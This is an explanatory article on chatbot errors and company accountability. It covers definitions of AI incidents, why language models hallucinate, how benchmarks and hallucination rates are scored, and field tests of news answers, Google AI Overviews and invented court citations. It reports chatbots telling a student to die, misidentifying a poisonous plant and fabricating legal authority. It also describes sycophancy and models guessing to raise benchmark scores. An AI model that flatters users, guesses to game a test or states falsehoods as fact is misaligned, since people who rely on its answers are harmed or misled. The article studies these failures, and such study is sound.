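# Chatbot Errors and Company Accountability: Hallucinations, Dangerous Answers and the Duty to Disclose Them

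## What counts as a chatbot error, and what it means to underreport one

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. More than a billion people now use AI systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, for help with homework, legal drafting, medical worries and loneliness. Some of the answers are false, and some endanger the user or someone else. Courts and legislatures are now examining what the companies know about these errors and what they tell users, investors and governments. The dispute is hard to follow because people use each of the terms "error", "incident" and "underreporting" to mean quite different things.

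### From language model to chatbot

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that takes text and calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. The program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it on a huge amount of text, then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers. On its own, the model has no store of checked facts to consult.

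A company turns the model into a product by adding other components. It writes instructions that precede every conversation and set the tone, the task and the subjects to avoid. It runs filters, often separate programs, that screen the user's message and the model's answer for forbidden content. Many chatbots can also search the web, and software pastes the pages it finds into the text that the model continues. Some store a memory of earlier conversations and add it to that text. Any of these components can introduce errors. In 2024 reporters found a Google AI product recommending that people eat at least one small rock a day for vitamins and minerals. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Google later limited the satirical and humour sites in its health answers, which suggests that the model had repeated a joke from a retrieved page rather than invented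 the advice.

A provider is a company that develops and supplies an AI system, and a deployer is a company that uses one in its own service. Google is both for Gemini, while a bank that runs its help desk on OpenAI's model is only a deployer. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of AI incidents with company filings, takes these terms from the European Union's AI Act, under which a person who uses a chatbot privately is not a deployer. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, use "deployer" more loosely. In one case at Meta, they listed the hackers who exploited the company's AI system as deployers alongside Meta. The distinction matters for underreporting because a deployer hears its own customers' complaints, a provider may be able to see the same fault elsewhere, and neither necessarily learns what the other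 has found.

### False answers and dangerous answers

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a chatbot presents as fact. A dangerous answer is one that makes physical or psychological harm more likely, whether or not it is true. The categories overlap, but a company can reduce one kind of error without affecting the other.

An invented court citation is a classic example of a hallucination. A lawyer asks for precedents, and the chatbot supplies a case name, a court and a page number for a case that doesn't exist. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives a legal drafting tool that fabricates authority for a court filing as a typical AI failure. Such an error can embarrass a law firm and seriously harm its client's interests, but it is unlikely to put anyone in hospital.

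An accurate answer can do much more harm. A woman in South Korea reportedly poisoned two men after consulting ChatGPT about drug interactions, according to *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* (2026), an entry in the news monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. If the answers were correct, their accuracy made them useful to her, and they would have passed a test of factual accuracy.

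Wrong advice to delay emergency care, such as telling a man with crushing chest pain that he has indigestion and can wait until morning, is both false and dangerous. Real cases are often harder to classify. Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old from Ireland, asked ChatGPT about a sore throat and put off seeing a doctor after it told him that cancer was unlikely. Months later he learned that he had late-stage oesophageal cancer. The summary of the OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) describes the reassurance as incorrect. But "unlikely" is a claim about probability, and most 37-year-old men with a sore throat do not have cancer, so whether the answer was false depends on the symptoms Tierney had described. It is much easier to establish that the answer was dangerous, because he relied on it and lost months.

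Some answers contain no factual claim that anyone could check. In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the challenges facing ageing adults when it produced a message addressed to "you, human" that called him a burden on society and ended by asking him to die. Reddy told CBS News that the message scared him for more than a day, and that it could have pushed someone who was alone and considering self-harm "over the edge". Google replied that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar outputs. Some people on forums suspected that Reddy had manipulated the chatbot. He denies provoking the message, and Google did not answer specific questions about whether such manipulation is possible. No measure of hallucination would count this message.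 In *Incident 845*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the case, an automatic classifier filed it under exposure to toxic content, a separate category from misinformation.

### Incidents and near misses

A wrong answer that nobody acts on is only an error. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that came close to causing harm. The same mistake can lead to either. The OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026) describes a user who relied on Doubao, an AI tool from the Douyin Group, to identify wild mushrooms, ate a toxic one and suffered acute kidney failure. This counts as an incident even though Doubao had also displayed explicit warnings. In another case, a woman sent ChatGPT a photograph of a poisonous plant growing in her backyard, and the chatbot identified it as carrot foliage. She nearly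 poisoned herself, according to her friend Kristi, a YouTuber whose account LADbible reported, which would make this a near miss. The chatbot had justified its answer by citing the plant's feathery leaves, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT 'Nearly Kills' Woman After Falsely Claiming Poisonous Plant is Safe*.

Official definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The OECD's definition, in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, so Reddy's fright could qualify. The OECD classes near misses as "hazards", its term for events that could plausibly have led to harm. The AI Incident Database includes both harm, even if only alleged, and near harm. Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm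 only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A bank employee stopping a customer from paying a voice-cloning fraudster would qualify, but a robot shutting down after detecting its own abnormal movement usually would not, because the safeguard is part of the robot.

The two definitions produce different totals. In August 2023, for example, news outlets reported that a meal planner from the New Zealand supermarket Pak 'n' Save, the Savey Meal-bot, had suggested a recipe that would create chlorine gas, after users entered household items that are not food. The AI Incident Database recorded this as *Incident 594* and lists "potential users" of the app as the harmed party. Under the OECD's wording, an event with only potential victims is a hazard, so the recipe counts as an incident in the database but not under the OECD's definition.

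In practice, neither organisation sticks closely to its wording. Under the archive's current guide, an incorrect answer that nobody relies on is usually an "issue" or a product error, so an editor might well leave out the chlorine recipe today. The OECD uses language models to sort news stories into incidents and hazards, as its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains. This process labelled a very similar story, about a recipe combining bleach and ammonia, as an incident. The OECD's *AI Recipe Generators Pose Health Risks with Dangerous Outputs* (2024) justifies the label by saying that the recipe "could cause" deadly gas, but that is the OECD's own test for a hazard.

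*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of "incident" as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses, while the laws that require companies to report use narrower definitions. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether a failure that recurs should count as one incident or many. This matters a great deal for chatbots because the same bad answer can reach thousands of people in a day. A count also means little without the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred.

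### Three ways an error goes unreported

Underreporting is the gap between the errors that occur and those that become known. An error may go unrecorded because nobody noticed it or wrote it down. The company may record an error but keep the record private. Or it may publish the error in words or numbers that make it look smaller than it was.

Unrecorded errors are the hardest to say anything about. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers monitor their systems with automatic classifiers that screen messages as they pass, slower checks on flagged messages, and periodic reviews of stored logs. These checks mainly target harmful or prohibited content. A fluent false statement about tax law may not trigger any of them, and a user who believes it has no reason to complain. Sidhu and colleagues also cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services where humans, rather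 than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents, a figure that excludes errors nobody noticed.

A company may have good reasons not to publish a recorded error. Conversations are private, and a detailed account of how a filter failed can help others get past it. The company may also have no legal duty to publish. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities but not to the public, so a company could comply in full while its users learn nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents for which they had company filings from both before and after the event, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 per cent of them. Those filings are meant for investors, and a company may leave out incidents that investors would not care about. The low figure therefore suggests that companies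 seldom volunteer incidents in these filings, but it is only weak evidence that they are hiding them.

A company can also understate errors more subtly, by averaging a serious fault into a reassuring overall rate or by describing as a possibility something that has already happened. Alphabet, Google's parent, named the relevant type of risk in its annual reports both before and after the Gemini message, according to the same study. An investor reading either report could have learned that AI might produce harmful content, which is different from learning that Gemini had told a student to die. Across the whole sample, only about 1 per cent of incidents led a company to revise its risk warnings in a way specific to the event. A general warning may be true, but it understates the problem when a reader would take "may" to mean that the harm has not yet happened.

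Downplaying is a stronger charge than underreporting because it concerns what the company knew as well as what it disclosed. A company cannot downplay an error it has never seen. If it failed to look, the complaint is about poor monitoring, and a claim that it deliberately avoided looking needs separate evidence. Silence about a recorded error amounts to downplaying only in some circumstances, chiefly when the company was making claims on the same subject or owed somebody the information. For example, a company that advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers while it holds a file of conversations about self-harm has misled people by leaving the file out. Without such a claim or a duty to report, a company may deserve criticism for secrecy, but it has not downplayed the error.

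A published understatement is the clearest candidate, but even then the company may have believed its own figure. Its test may have been badly designed, or the engineers who knew better may never have spoken to the people who wrote the announcement. An accuser has to show that contrary information existed inside the company when it made the statement, and that the people responsible for the statement had that information or deliberately avoided it. For a claim made in June, a test result from March is relevant evidence but a complaint that arrived in July is not. The accuser also has to show this for the specific company accused, because providers and deployers, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, may lack a full picture of risks that arise across several organisations.

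Google's reply to Reddy is a fair test of these distinctions. Google called the message "non-sensical", an odd description of a grammatical message aimed at the reader, and the Reddys objected that the word made light of something potentially fatal. Google plainly knew about the message when it commented, but in the same statement it conceded that the response broke its rules and said it had acted. To show that Google was downplaying the error and had not just chosen a poor word, a critic would need more evidence, such as records showing that Google knew of similar messages to other users or that its engineers had judged the output more serious than the public comment implied. CBS News reported no such evidence.

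### Liability and the duty to disclose

Reddy raised "the question of liability of harm". Liability is legal responsibility for damage. Usually, someone who has suffered a loss sues and must prove that the company's product or conduct caused the loss. A disclosure duty is an obligation to tell a regulator, investors, users or the public about an error or a risk, and it can apply before anyone is hurt and without a lawsuit. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, must describe their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. That duty covers harm to a chatbot's users only when the harm threatens to become a financial problem for the company.

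Reporting and liability also have different purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists several uses of incident reports, including preventing a repeat of past harms, finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. None of these requires a finding of fault. The two obligations do overlap, because a company may be liable for making a material misstatement to investors or telling them a misleading half-truth. But a company can disclose a danger fully and still have to pay the person it injures, or break a reporting rule over an error that injured nobody. If the woman with the poisonous plant in her backyard came to no harm, she would have little to sue over, but a reporting rule that covered near misses could still require OpenAI, once it learned of the case, to report what its chatbot had told her.

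## Why chatbots state falsehoods and how the rate is measured

ChatGPT mistook a poisonous plant for carrot foliage and cited its feathery leaves as evidence. Hallucinations often include convincing details because developers first train a model to continue text plausibly and only then train it to answer questions well. Both stages leave errors, and the tests developers use to compare models can lead to more.

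### Plausible text and missing facts

The first stage, called pretraining, fits the model's probabilities to an enormous collection of documents. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, explains that the model repeats some of the mistakes and outdated information in those documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that pretraining would create pressure towards false statements even if every document were true. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

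"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but nothing about a person's name predicts their date of birth. The model learns from many biographies that a date belongs after "was born on", so it can supply a plausible date even if the training text never mentioned that person's birthday.

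The proof compares writing a statement with the seemingly easier job of judging one. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements come from true training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take the quiz without further training, by marking a statement as valid whenever it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues showed that the model's error rate as a writer has a floor that depends on its error rate as a judge:

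writing error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The first correction is small when falsehoods greatly outnumber the |V| valid statements. The second, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the statements it marks as valid and the combined frequency of those statements in true text.

The model can make two kinds of mistake as a judge, and each corresponds to errors in what it writes. If it marks a falsehood as valid, it has given that falsehood a probability above 1/|E| and will write it that often. If it rejects true statements, it has given them low probabilities. A calibrated model must write low-probability statements about as often as they occur in true text, and most of the ones it writes will be false, because valid ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of its output. The factor of 2 appears because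 true and false statements each make up half the quiz.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the first correction is about half a percentage point. A well-calibrated model that misjudged 10 per cent of birthday statements would therefore give a false date at least 19 per cent of the time. Pretraining keeps δ small because, whenever the two totals differ, the model would fit the training text better if its probabilities were scaled up or down.

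A program that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates human text very poorly, so its δ is very large and the bound sets no minimum error rate for it. The theorem therefore covers models fresh from pretraining and leaves open how far later training can reduce the errors. Kalai and colleagues reject the popular claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a database of answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it declined every other question.

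A second theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least the share of training examples that are the only mention of their fact, again minus corrections. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely err on the capitals of countries, which appear in the training text many times. The theorem's reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how many remain unseen.

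The corrections matter more here. One of them is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, it is about 12 percentage points, which reduces the guaranteed 20 per cent to less than 8. With ten billion examples, it is less than 0.2 percentage points.

These theorems also depend on a simplified idea of truth. An earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as whatever the source documents contain, as the follow-up *Innovation* (2026) points out. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper avoids this by separating valid statements from errors at the outset and assuming that the training text contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the rate.

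### Errors about facts the model has learned

Chatbots sometimes hallucinate even when the question contains all the information they need. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The model processes text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and correctly counted one D.

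In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for errors about facts that a model can state correctly. They wrote biographies that fitted two similar scientists, added one detail that ruled out one of them, and asked the model to choose. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent depending on the model and its settings, and many of the errors came from models that had answered the separate questions correctly. For example, a model might state that Einstein formulated special relativity and still pick him for a description of a physicist who did not.

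The same thing happens with practical advice. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this type, Hu and colleagues measured error rates of 3.6 per cent for Gemini, 8.8 for GPT, 16.2 for Claude and 36.4 for DeepSeek. They designed the questions as traps, so the rates are a poor guide to how often models make errors in ordinary conversations.

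Hu and colleagues argue that these errors occur because "50 metres" and "walk" appear together so often in training text that the association overrides the purpose of the trip. Their mathematical model cannot establish this, because it assumes that the question does not shift the balance between the competing cues. Their experiments are better evidence, and show at least that giving a language model more facts will not remove every false answer.

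### Tests that reward a guess

The later training on people's ratings reduces hallucinations, but it can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than answer accurately. A sycophantic chatbot may confirm a false belief simply because the user stated it.

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining problem to scoring. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compete, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a hallucination.

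This scoring can rank a model that makes more errors above one that makes fewer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work published in *Nature*.

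Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself and to deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70 per cent it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline. The break-even point is exactly 75 per cent. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty at this threshold as 2, which would make a guess worthwhile at anything above 67 per cent.)

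Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty tested. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, even though their instructions included the rule, so they would have done better by declining every question.

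A stated penalty therefore isn't enough unless training teaches the model to act on it, and an earlier attempt at such training had failed. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a step in how the training method adjusts scores. The method generates several answers to a question, scores them, subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Most groups of answers contained only one or two different scores. If every answer had the same score, the model had nothing to learn from, and if there were two scores, the division cancelled the effect of the penalty's size, so a 9-point penalty had the same effect on the model as a 1-point penalty.

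He and colleagues removed the division and shrank the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. When they raised the requested accuracy from 10 to 90 per cent, a small model declined about 49 per cent of questions, up from 19, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. The method made the model respond to the threshold, but its accuracy was still about nine points below the 90 per cent requested.

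Developers can build on the probabilities a model gives its answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, in GPT-4o, these probabilities predict both whether an answer is correct and whether the model will decline to answer. Without any instruction about a threshold, GPT-4o declined half the time when its confidence was about 77 per cent.

All this makes it plausible that scoring contributes to hallucination, but it doesn't show how much. OpenAI concedes in its public summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers also choose their own training rewards. A leaderboard that favours guessing gives them a commercial reason to train models to guess, but it does not force them to.

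### What search, citations and abstention training change

Search helps most with rare facts. A chatbot can look up a birthday that it didn't learn in training, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. But some questions have no answer online, and a model trained to guess may still guess after an unsuccessful search. Search also doesn't prevent errors such as miscounting the letters in a word. It can even introduce falsehoods, as when Google's AI product repeated a joke about eating rocks.

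A model also needs some knowledge to search well. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), an article by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the example of a question about "MCP", which stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model without this knowledge may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and accurately summarise irrelevant pages.

Citations make an answer easier to check, provided that the source exists and supports the claim. Even professional evaluators don't always verify this. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* instructs the models that grade AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, to judge citations on whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed", because they cannot open the source files. An invented reference in the right format could pass. The company is stricter in a test of legal work, where graders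 compare the finished document with its sources and give no credit to a task that contains a material hallucination.

Abstention training turns some wrong answers into "I don't know". It also makes the model decline some questions that it would have answered correctly, so customers may find the model less useful. The training does not prevent errors made with high confidence, because the model declines only when its confidence is low.

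### How a hallucination rate is calculated

Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Omniscience, which tests what a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it cannot. In the original design, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), software generates questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering, and discards any questions that are too easy for leading models. The model under test has no access to search and is told that declining is better than answering wrongly. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

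The current version, 1.1, defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every correct answer, so the rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer on the questions it failed to get right. A separate net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and scales the result from −100 to 100.

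As of early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67. For every 100 questions, it answered 79 correctly and 79 − 67 = 12 incorrectly, and on the other nine it declined or was partially correct. Its hallucination rate is the 12 incorrect answers divided by the 21 questions it did not answer correctly, or about 57 per cent. The published figures are rounded, so the exact rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 63 per cent.

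| Figure for Claude Fable 5.2 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79 of 100 questions | 79% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Wrong answers among questions attempted | 12 of 91 to 100 | 12–13% |
| Hallucination rate | 12 of the 21 not answered correctly | about 57% |

Gemini 4 Argon, from Google, has a hallucination rate of 4 per cent. Settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places for net score, and the third scored 64, so Argon's accuracy can be no higher than about 66 per cent. Argon therefore fails to answer at least a third of the questions correctly, but it gives a wrong answer to only about one to four questions in a hundred, compared with Fable's 12.

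Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is. The net score subtracts one correct answer for each error, which puts Fable ahead. If each error lost 3 points, as in the example with a threshold of 75 per cent, the same answers would give Fable 79 − 36 = 43 points, and Argon would overtake it with any accuracy above about 49 per cent. A user asking about drug doses might reasonably prefer Argon, while someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer Fable.

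A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8 per cent. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, which is smaller still.

A model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns to answer one more question correctly. Suppose Fable correctly answered one of the questions it had declined. It would still make 12 errors, but out of 20 questions not answered correctly instead of 21, so its rate would rise from 57 to 60 per cent. Artificial Analysis counts accuracy for 10 per cent of its overall index of model intelligence and avoidance of hallucination for 5 per cent. With those weights, the extra correct answer would slightly lower Fable's overall result.

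### The number a company could truthfully publish

Writers sometimes confuse the denominators of these figures. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54 per cent accuracy and an 88 per cent hallucination rate. Under that definition, the two figures would add up to 142 per cent of its answers. The correct denominator is the 46 per cent of questions the model did not answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88 per cent of those, or about 40 per cent of all questions. The difference between 54 and 40 matches the model's reported net score of 13, allowing for rounding.

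A company can choose the denominator for its error rate. Anthropic could truthfully say that Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to 12 per cent of difficult questions, and a critic could say, just as truthfully, that it hallucinated on 57 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Either figure would mislead a reader who took it for the share of false answers in everyday use.

The first figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. If a tester added 900 easy questions to the 100 hard ones and Fable answered all the easy ones correctly, its wrong answers would fall from 12 per cent to 1.2 per cent of the total without any change to the model. The AA-Omniscience formula, despite its oddities, has the advantage that Fable's rate would stay at 57 per cent, because correct answers do not enter the denominator.

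AA-Omniscience tests a model's memory, but the chatbot that customers use may search the web, so a company could fairly argue that a test with search describes its product better. The AA-Omniscience instructions also tell the model that declining is better than being wrong. Customers don't normally tell a chatbot this, and without that instruction a model may guess more often. Anyone who publishes a rate should therefore also state what instructions the model received and whether it could search.

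Scores also depend on the version of the test. In November 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus led the original AA-Omniscience with a net score of 4.8, and only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. For version 1.1, launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the number of questions from 6,000 to 3,000. It removed those that had become too easy and those it had already published, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, which the company attributes to the questions rather than to any decline in the models. If a developer quoted its own model's score from the original test beside a competitor's score from version 1.1, both figures would be genuine, but Artificial Analysis says they are not directly comparable.

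## False answers found in chatbots in use

Some evidence of chatbot errors comes closer to everyday use than benchmarks, which test models on questions and instructions that a tester has chosen. Journalists and researchers have checked what chatbots tell people about the news, web searches and bank products. Judges have found invented citations in court filings, and a security researcher has tested models on programmers' questions.

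### News

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to each chatbot, in 14 languages. The EBU's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers 2,709 answers. The organisers based the questions on real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not choose them for difficulty. The 271 journalists who rated the answers did not know which chatbot had produced them.

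The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20 per cent. The accuracy figure is the better guide to how often the chatbots were wrong, because the 45 per cent includes accurate answers that cited no source or lacked context. Many of the factual errors were outdated information. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him, and Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer.

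Gemini did worst overall, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 37 per cent for Copilot, the next worst. Nearly all of the gap came from problems with sourcing. Gemini did best on factual accuracy alone, excluding misquotations, with significant errors in 14 per cent of its answers, according to the counts in the EBU's appendix. ChatGPT did worst on that measure, with 20 per cent.

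The test probably raised the error rates by starting each question with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Ordinary users rarely make this request, and it gave the chatbots an extra chance to misattribute something. Broadcasters that normally block chatbots from their websites lifted the blocks for the test, which probably lowered the error rates. The journalists may have been strict, because their employers compete with chatbots for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Project teams rechecked every significant problem that the journalists reported, which guards against unfair marks but would not catch errors the journalists missed.

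The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent. The comparison is rough. It rests on 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The second round used free versions of the chatbots, while the first mostly used paid ones, which would tend to hide an improvement. The second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which would tend to exaggerate any improvement.

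All of these chatbots have since changed, but the trade press was still quoting the October 2025 figures in July 2026, as in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Two smaller tests are more recent. In one, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and rated their answers to 22 of them. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, but sometimes gave outdated figures as current or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Full Fact also saw chatbots' answers change from one day to the next.

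The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, ran the other test. They put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

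### Search summaries

Google's AI Overviews are the best-known of these summaries. They are now the first result that Google's 2.5 billion monthly users see, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of the Overviews' medical answers. Unlike a chatbot, which people choose to open, an Overview appears whether or not the user wanted an AI answer.

The *New York Times* asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test Google's AI Overviews on OpenAI's SimpleQA questions. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), the Star's reprint of the newspaper's article, gives the results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model handled the hardest questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 per cent.

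Over the same period, the links became less useful for checking answers. In October, 37 per cent of correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them, and by February 56 per cent did. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54 per cent to 40 per cent. The Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. It cited a Facebook page that didn't mention the date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years.

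A Google spokesperson said that the study had "serious holes" and objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Errors in the answer key could make Overviews look less accurate than they are, but they would have affected both rounds. They matter less for the finding about links, which comes from comparing answers with the linked pages. The objection about the choice of questions is stronger, because few people search for facts as obscure as the year a cellist entered a hall of fame. Oumi also used an AI system to judge the answers, which can itself make mistakes.

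*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) avoided artificial questions by using searches that were trending on Google in the United States. The researchers ran 55,393 of them between 13 March and 21 April 2026, split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages cited for it. The cited pages failed to support 11 per cent of the claims. About 4 per cent conflicted with the cited page, and for the other 7 per cent the researchers found nothing relevant in the text they could retrieve. Some of that 7 per cent may have had support in text that their software missed. The test is also a poor measure of truth, because a claim can match a mistaken page or be correct without support from its source.

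Google has said that Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because they draw on retrieved pages. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in Overviews were more credible, on average, than the ordinary results on the same page. But whether a source supported the claim had little to do with the source's quality, so choosing better websites would not solve the problem.

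Xu and colleagues' data also suggest that Overviews produce fewer errors than the tens of millions an hour reported in the *New York Times* article. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and an error rate of 9 per cent would give about 51 million errors an hour if every search produced an Overview. Xu and colleagues saw one on only 13.7 per cent of their searches, which would reduce the total to about 7 million an hour. This lower estimate still assumes that trending searches are typical of all searches and that Oumi's questions are typical of searches that produce an Overview.

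### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, most often citations of cases that do not exist. It listed 116 cases in late May 2025, according to the programmer Willison's blog (2025), and about 712 at the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

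Charlotin includes a decision when the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions where the use of AI was unconfirmed. The count is good evidence that fabricated authorities regularly reach judges. It doesn't measure how often chatbots invent citations, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many false citations went unchallenged. The count could have grown because of more errors, wider use of chatbots, or more careful checking by judges and opposing lawyers. One entry can also cover several errors. In a British immigration case, Charlotin recorded one fabricated precedent and four misrepresented ones.

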